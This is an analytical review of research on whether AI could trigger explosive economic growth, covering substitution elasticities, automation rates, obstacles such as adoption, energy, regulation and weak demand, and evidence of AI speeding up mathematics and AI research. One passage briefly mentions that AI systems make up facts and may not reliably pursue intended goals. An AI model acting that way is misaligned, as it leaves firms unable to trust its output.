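If a laboratory that spends half its budget on experiments suddenly got unlimited free researchers but no more chips for experiments, the gain in its research output would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. Output would rise by 8 percent if σ were 0.1, double if it were 0.5, and rise 16-fold if it were 0.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu that range from researchers and chips being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other,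 so the evidence is compatible with all three results.

Tadepalli's own model leaves out experiments and covers only whether AI can take over enough of the researchers' thinking for AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. He finds that this requires each doubling of the total research done so far to at least double both the work that the existing chips can do and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research, as in the formula above.

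Tadepalli estimates that doubling research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough, and raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold. The 11-fold estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do.

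If he is right, tasks that still need people are not the main obstacle to faster AI research. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations, and in most of the others AI's efficiency improves too slowly for that to happen. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat 49 percent as a probability. His approach also ranks tasks only by how long they take a person. Choosing a good research question might take an hour and still be harder for AI than a month of programming. Task length would then be a poor guide to how much human work is left.

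### How fast would automation have to advance?

Growth can accelerate even if people always have some tasks left to do, because the limit on output rises as the human share of tasks shrinks. With σ at 0.5, the limit quadruples each time that share halves. Davidson and colleagues' model can therefore still reach a singularity with weak links, as long as automation advances fast enough.

The formula for maximum output also gives the minimum speed needed for a given growth rate. The table gives the highest growth rate an economy can sustain if the number of workers is constant and people don't get better at individual tasks.

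| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 4% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| 20% | 38% | 56% | 75% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in the US since 1950. The rate in the computer industry is 4 percent. With σ at 0.3, economic growth of 30 percent a year would require a rate of about 17 percent, some nine times the historical US rate. The number of machines would also have to grow fast enough to do all that work, or machines would become the scarce input instead of people.

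For growth to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that humans do has to fall quickly as technology improves. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, with σ at 0.5, β at 1 and no duplicated work, each doubling of technology must remove more than 29 percent of the remaining human tasks. With β at 3.1, it must remove about two thirds.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the main reasons automation would speed up so much. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. Baumol's cost disease strengthens their incentive to do this, since the more people spend on a task, the more a company can earn by automating it.

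*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar idea. In the model, machines learn from the data they generate, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put extra machines into the tasks with the least data. Automation then keeps spreading fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect and raise capital's share of income. This result is theoretical and assumes that the machines are limited by a lack of data.

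Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a separate class of digital workers whose number grows with investment, and separating ideas about AI from other ideas so that AI can improve itself. AI might make researchers less likely to duplicate each other's work, or it might make new ideas harder to find, so λ and β may not stay at their historical values. It might also help people do the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them, which the model doesn't allow.

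These are good reasons to doubt that the next fifty years will look like the last seventy. But Coey was responding to the January draft, and the computer-industry simulation has since addressed some of his points. He also acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. And firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive work, yet by Jones and Tonetti's measure the pace of automation has stayed near 2 percent a year since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. The critics are right only if AI is better than earlier machines at moving from one task to the next.

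### What is the right value of σ?

Nobody has measured σ between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can't. Economists mostly rely instead on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower, because these estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

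Models that predict faster growth tend to use higher values. Tadepalli reports a range of 0.5 to 0.67 in models of AI-driven growth and adopts 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE, while allowing for anything from 0 to 0.83. Jones and Tonetti have lowered their value to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*.

All these estimates come from economies in which the balance between machines and people changed gradually, so they are weak evidence about what happens when one kind of work becomes thousands of times cheaper within a few years. There is good evidence that σ is below 1, including the falling income share of computers, but its exact value is close to a guess.

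The disagreement about σ matters less than it seems. Even if σ is 0.3, automating 90 percent of human tasks would allow output to rise 27-fold, an increase that would take about 166 years at 2 percent annual growth. The larger disagreement is about how soon AI could do 90 percent of those tasks, including the physical ones.

### How much work can AI do now?

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct measures of how well AI does office work. It is based on freelance projects that people were paid to do, and the score is the share of projects on which an AI system's result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos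 5.2*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent.

Projects have weak links too, which may help explain why the success rate rose so steeply. If a project had ten steps that all had to succeed, a 2.5 percent success rate would mean getting each step right about 69 percent of the time, and a 41.3 percent rate would mean about 92 percent. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore appear as a sudden jump in the share of projects that succeed.

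If AI could do 41 percent of all cognitive work, and cognitive work is half of what people do, as Jones and Tonetti assume, then AI could do about a fifth of human work. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, that could raise output by at most 40 to 60 percent, even if every firm adopted AI at once. This estimate is very rough, because freelance projects are not a representative sample of office jobs, and someone still has to check which 41 percent of the results are good. But the score rose 16-fold in about a year, so the historical 2 percent pace seems unlikely to continue for long, at least for work on a computer.

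AI is further behind in physical work, though robots are improving. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, published in November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept with a narrow range of tasks. The same month, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in a broader set of ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result shows that a robot could do a plumber's job, or do it more cheaply than a plumber.

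*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows how long AI could take to automate physical work after it has automated cognitive work. In the paper's example, physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones. If computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. In between, workers still receive half of all income.

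That 80-year gap depends mostly on the slow growth of computing. If computing power doubled every ten months, as Epoch AI estimates it has recently, the physical work would be automated after about 22 years instead of 92. Few people expect that pace to last two decades, and Bara describes his computing requirements as rough estimates, so the example is more useful for showing what the gap depends on than for predicting its length.

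Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once robots can do the remaining human work, because people's slow improvement no longer limits growth.

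The logic is sound, but the date depends on the assumption that robots now need mainly ordinary engineering, more data and more computing. Some of the listed tasks may also stay human because customers want a person, and that work counts towards GDP whether or not it helps build more robots. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after 2030, but expects most of them to be things like energy instead of human labour.

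## What else could slow AI's effect on growth?

Even if AI could do almost everything people do, and no remaining human task held back output, growth could still be slower than expected. Firms would have to adopt the technology, get enough electricity and chips, comply with the law and find customers.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years requires five things at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Cyberattacks that use AI must not destroy much of the gain. Automated research has to make technology improve explosively. They doubt that all five will hold, however capable AI becomes.

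Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that growth could reach 30 percent a year and found none of them decisive. If AI can do most or all human work, they think such growth is about as likely as not by 2100, and that any estimate below 20 percent is unreasonably low.

Both could be right, because they consider different time spans. A 20-year delay would prove Moll and Imas right but would hardly affect a forecast for 2100. It therefore matters a great deal whether an obstacle would prevent explosive growth or only postpone it.

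| Obstacle | Place in Moll and Imas's list | Erdil and Besiroglu's view of whether it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow automation | 1 | unlikely |
| Customers who prefer human work | 2 | very unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or equipment | 2 | unlikely |
| Weak demand or investment | 3 | not discussed |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | not discussed |
| Research that gets too hard | 5 | very unlikely |
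| Regulation | – | unlikely |
| AI that firms cannot trust | – | unlikely |
| GDP figures that miss the gains | discussed separately | unlikely |
| Laws of physics | – | very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | – | very unlikely |

Several small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each "unlikely" obstacle had a 15 percent chance of blocking explosive growth and each "very unlikely" one a 5 percent chance. If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the obstacles are not independent, because AI good enough to get around one could probably get around others. Moll and Imas's five assumptions are not independent either, so all five are more likely to hold together than their separate probabilities suggest.

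### Slow adoption

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. The economic historian Paul David made this explanation well known in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had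 not raised productivity either.

Firms that adopt a new technology also spend time and money on retraining and reorganising. Official statistics record these costs but mostly miss the know-how they create, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, cites a US Census Bureau paper that found it among early industrial users of AI. Messer builds AI products for businesses, and his informed guess is that AI will show up in productivity statistics after five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers.

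The delay may well be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because offices already have the computers they need to use AI, and AI agents can do some of the work of switching, such as rewriting old software. But a firm that uses AI to draft contracts and then sends them through the same five approvals hasn't reorganized its work, much like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. Moll and Imas also stress that AI differs from a million new workers joining the economy, and they list "messy jobs" among the things firms may fail to automate fully.

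Physical work will probably take longer to automate. In a 2026 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Charles Jones said that good robots might need perhaps a decade of repeated improvement, even with AI helping to design them. He added that if AI and robots could then do every task, standard growth models would predict explosive growth.

A slow rollout prevents explosive growth only if it spreads the gains over enough years. The table shows how many years a given rise in output must take to keep average growth below each rate.

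| Total rise in output | Years needed to stay below 30% a year | Years needed to stay below 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 | 24 |
| 100 times | 18 | 48 |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 72 |
| 10,000 times | 35 | 97 |

Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible path from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation would take about 30 to 40 years. They base this on studies that estimate how much more computing full automation would need. The highest estimate is about ten billion times as much.

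Growth would also be uneven. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year, with unlimited productivity at each. Output quadruples over the first 50 years, growing less than 3 percent a year. It also quadruples between years 90 and 95, growing 32 percent a year, because the last remaining tasks are what limit total output.

In some models, growth accelerates much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating 30 percent of tasks at most doubles output, so it can produce growth of 20 percent a year only if it happens within about four years.

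Adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt double-digit growth before 2040, but a much weaker reason to doubt it by 2100.

### Energy, chips and laboratory time

Land would run short sooner than energy. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, so that area could grow roughly 67-fold. If output needed as much land per dollar as it does today, growth of 30 percent a year would use up the rest in 16 years. Limits on land and energy could therefore end explosive growth, but they would probably not prevent it from starting.

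The speed of construction is a more immediate problem. Power stations and chip factories take years to plan and build, and 30 percent growth requires the stock of them to grow by about 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, so the world, with AI's help, would need to double China's best rate. But China is a weak precedent because its growth was catch-up growth.

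They also consider how often new bottlenecks have appeared. By their estimate, growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era, and one major bottleneck, slower population growth, appeared during that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten, though one past bottleneck is very little evidence either way. They settle on a much lower figure because they cannot identify a specific input that would run short in time.

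Computing costs could cause a shorter delay. If the human brain does ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, an AI worker would cost $150,000 instead of $15,000, which is too much for explosive growth in their model. They cite evidence that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would close this tenfold gap in about eight years. But a rush to buy AI workers could push chip prices up, which their calculation doesn't include.

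Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a more basic objection. If doubling machines, chips and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually slows, but if it slightly more than doubles output, output in the equations goes to infinity. The forecast therefore seems to depend on a small difference in how much output rises.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that a larger economy also finds more ideas. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, they calculate that growth accelerates as long as doubling these inputs raises output by at least 60 percent, before counting any new ideas. Today's economies seem to be well above that level, but they admit that an economy short of land or energy might not be. The objection is also more serious for a singularity than for a few decades of fast growth, since scarce land slowed growth only gradually in the earlier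 example.

Delays in research could also slow AI's effect on growth. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, notes that even if AI summarised all the relevant papers, scientists would still have to wait for an ethics board to approve their work. Adding researchers doesn't always remove such delays. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, one speaker compares research to improving an assembly line, where engineers can achieve only so much in five minutes, however many there are.

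Suppose a project takes four years, including one year of experiments that nobody can shorten. Unlimited AI researchers could finish it at most four times as fast. They could also run more experiments at once and choose better ones, so total progress might speed up by more than that. The time experiments take does limit how fast research can go, but nobody knows how close today's research is to that limit.

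Explosive growth may not require faster research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap enough AI workers are sufficient to produce it, even without new technology. Moll and Imas's fifth assumption therefore makes explosive growth easier but isn't strictly necessary.

### Law, trust and public opposition

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways governments could slow AI. They could restrict the largest training runs, which are the computing jobs that create new AI systems. They could bar AI from certain work, such as treating patients without human supervision. Or they could use copyright law to limit the data that developers train on. Even without a ban, firms might keep people in charge of some tasks because they fear lawsuits.

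Limits on training runs would be easiest to enforce at first, because the largest runs need huge data centres. Enforcement would get harder as software improved and training needed less computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for image-recognition systems, in which the computing needed for a given result halved every 9 or 16 months. At those rates, the requirement would fall a thousandfold in about 8 to 13 years, and many more organisations could afford to train a powerful system.

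Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s tried to keep its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Workers and smugglers still took machines and blueprints abroad, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that any country that held back on AI would risk falling behind its rivals, so they expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

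This example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from crossing borders. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can keep machines out of its own hospitals and courts, where inspectors can check and professional bodies have an interest in the rules. If law and custom reserved 25 percent of tasks for people and σ were one third, output could rise at most eightfold, a limit that growth of 30 percent a year would reach in eight years. Licensing rules could therefore prevent a long explosion in growth if they covered a large part of the economy and lasted for decades.

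Firms may also limit their use of AI because they don't trust it. AI systems sometimes make up facts, and researchers have not solved the alignment problem of making them reliably pursue the goals people intend. If people have to check every important decision, that checking limits output. Epoch AI's summary of the review ranks alignment among the strongest objections, along with regulation and the chance that automation takes a century or more. Firms would have strong financial reasons to fix the problem, but they may not be able to.

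Public opposition could lead to stricter rules, which Erdil and Besiroglu think is more likely if AI systems fail in large, visible ways that frighten people. If only one town opposes a data centre, a company can build it elsewhere, so local opposition mostly causes delays and raises costs. Mass unemployment could make opposition much more widespread. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. Unemployment on that scale would give politicians a much stronger reason to restrict AI itself.

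### Who would buy the output?

Workers spend a larger share of their income than the owners of capital do. If AI moves income from workers to owners, total spending could fall short of what the economy can produce.

Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60 and spend 90 percent of it, and owners receive 40 and spend half. They consume 74 in total, which leaves 26 for investment. AI then doubles what the economy can produce to 200, but workers still receive only 60, so owners would receive 140. Consumption would rise to 124, and firms would have to invest the remaining 76. If they don't want to invest nearly three times as much as before, output will fall short of 200.

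*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models this problem. Automation raises the share of output that goes to investment and shrinks the share that goes to consumers, whose spending ultimately provides the return on new AI. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, uses the model in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* to describe a "demand bottleneck", in which firms that expect too few customers don't automate the next task, and productivity stalls even though the technology works.

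The LessWrong post *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) replies that AI companies could buy from each other. One company might sell chips to another in return for energy, and both could keep expanding without any human customers. This is logically possible, and firms already sell a great deal to other firms. But today's companies answer to shareholders who eventually want to spend their profits, so the argument is strongest if future companies pursue growth for its own sake.

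Fast growth also needs high investment, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that saving could rise if AI concentrates wealth among people who save a lot. The same shift in income therefore speeds up growth if firms invest the savings, and slows it if they don't.

Governments can influence which of these happens. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), central banks can turn an AI slump into a boom by making borrowing cheaper, although AI worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment. Governments could also tax owners and give the money to people who would spend it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Alex Imas's blog, concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, but that lost wages could keep growth near the low end of current forecasts. Weak demand looks more like a problem that policy can reduce than a permanent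 limit on growth.

AI may also add less to growth if people don't want what it makes. In her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle complains that most studies are about how AI will raise productivity and few are about what the extra productivity is for. Some customers will also insist on a human teacher or therapist, as chess fans watch human players who would lose to a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks are like this, and calculate that output could still rise at least a thousandfold if σ is about 0.7. They also argue that people would find uses for far more income, since the richest people already consume many times the average without new technology.

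### Will investors keep paying?

AI companies are spending heavily in the hope of large profits later, so they depend on investors' patience. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) suggests that productivity may have to nearly triple for the industry's trillion-dollar investment to pay off. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* that 60 percent of investors in a Barclays survey saw AI financing as a problem. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips were already struggling to borrow.

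If investors lost confidence, the direct damage to the US economy would probably be modest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment. Higher share prices, which encourage shareholders to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6 percent. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the economy would lose roughly that amount.

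The effect on AI could be larger, because companies would buy fewer chips and train smaller systems. The fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid before the dot-com crash of 2000 stayed useful for many years afterwards. AI chips lose their value much faster, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume that each one lasts three years, so a long pause in investment would shrink the computing power available. But if AI could do a worker's job for a fraction of the wage, buying chips would be profitable and investors would return. A crash is therefore more likely to delay explosive growth by years than to prevent it.

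Cyberattacks that use AI, the subject of Moll and Imas's fourth assumption, could destroy some of the gains as well.

### What GDP leaves out

AI could also make people much better off without this showing up in GDP. GDP counts what people pay, so it mostly misses free services such as Wikipedia. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free online content would have raised measured US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Other estimates are somewhat higher, but only tenths of a point.

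New products are harder to account for. Suppose an AI system gives medical advice for $1 that is as good as a $100 visit to a doctor. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a 99 percent fall in price, and measured real output rises. If they treat the AI system as a new product, they don't record the price fall. Statistical agencies also add new products to their figures late, as they did with electric cars.

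As a product gets cheaper, it can end up adding almost nothing to GDP growth, even if statisticians measure it perfectly. They weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If AI services make up 10 percent of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, they add about 10 percentage points to growth. If their price then falls so far that they make up only 1 percent of spending, another doubling adds about one point.

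This weighting makes sense because a low price means that people place little value on having one more unit. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in a simple model of consumer demand, GDP weighted this way grows exactly as fast as the benefit people get from everything they buy. Even a thousandfold increase in computer-generated text might therefore benefit people very little.

Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement errors are unlikely to hide growth of 30 percent a year, partly because statistical agencies would have more money and better tools in a richer economy. The errors would have to be far larger than any economists have found for computers and the internet. People's preferences could still hold down GDP growth while energy use, chip production or military power grew explosively, so an explosion might show up in those measures but not in GDP.

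## Is AI already producing new ideas?

People did almost all research until 2026, when that began to change. AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. There is much less evidence from laboratory science.

### Who did what in mathematics

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found a proof in May 2026 that the conjecture is false, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

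*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model solved a somewhat famous problem. Solutions to more famous problems soon followed. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

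On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. A known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits the error in that estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

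*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the harder setting where they might work again. Claude then made dozens of contributions that amazed him. One was to suggest the length of a long chain of transformations used in the proof. The proof is adapted from an older argument about a related problem, which relies on a property called multiplicity. That property is hard to find in whole numbers, so the new proof uses the chain to imitate it. The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers only six weeks, starting with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

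Claude had already tried the problem with less guidance. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in August 2026 the model raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic says this was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the hypothesis itself. Alpöge and a colleague then examined how the work related to earlier results.

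*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without an exceptionally talented mathematician to guide it. The difference between August and November supports this only weakly, because Anthropic's models may also have improved in those three months. Marcus also complains that the proof is enormous and has taught mathematicians nothing general so far. The complaint about size was soon outdated, because a shorter version appeared five days after the original. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that version, which has 76,000 lines.

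People might also have made this discovery without AI. Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the proof holds up, Claude only made the discovery come sooner.

The third result is about matrices, the grids of numbers that AI systems multiply constantly. The ordinary method needs about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. People had defined the problem and found all the earlier improvements.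 Outside researchers have since proved for themselves that the new method works.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI has helped to build AI for years. Ord cites work from 2016 that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks. AI now does more of the everyday work of AI development.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures. The hours are the time a person would need to do the task.

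| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of work | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but the agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person a morning. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it clearly values the help. It also says people are still central to AI development.

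METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, suggest that AI can handle much longer tasks than it could in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour then, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check.

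Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

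Even 12 hours is far longer than OpenAI's own data suggest, since its agents finished fewer than half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because OpenAI counts only tasks that needed no human intervention. But real research tasks also have vaguer goals than test tasks and depend on other people's code and decisions. METR's chart is good evidence that AI is improving fast, but it is not a reliable measure of how long AI can work alone in a real laboratory.

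Neither measure shows whether AI research itself has sped up. METR investigated this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. In the idea production function with λ at 0.75, slightly more than doubling research effort would have the same effect.

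According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

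Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the conclusion unsurprising but concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

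An experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because of the random assignment, this difference is unlikely to come from better researchers choosing the better model. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured goal, and no group worked without AI.

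Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, though Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to later work.

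The speed-up also seems to be uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train AI on such problems by trial and error, because a computer can mark each attempt. Judgement is harder to train. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested models by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

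AI has therefore probably sped up research at Anthropic, perhaps by a lot, but the evidence for the industry is mixed. The estimates also mostly measure progress on benchmarks, which could overstate progress on the open-ended work that AI still does badly.

### Drugs, materials and biology

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists in a materials laboratory who received an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials. For several months it was the most widely cited evidence on AI in science, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Neither the 44 percent figure nor any forecast that relies on it is usable as evidence.

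A more solid case comes from medicine, where Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that its drug rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial had only about 18 patients in each group and mainly tested safety, so it doesn't prove that the drug works.

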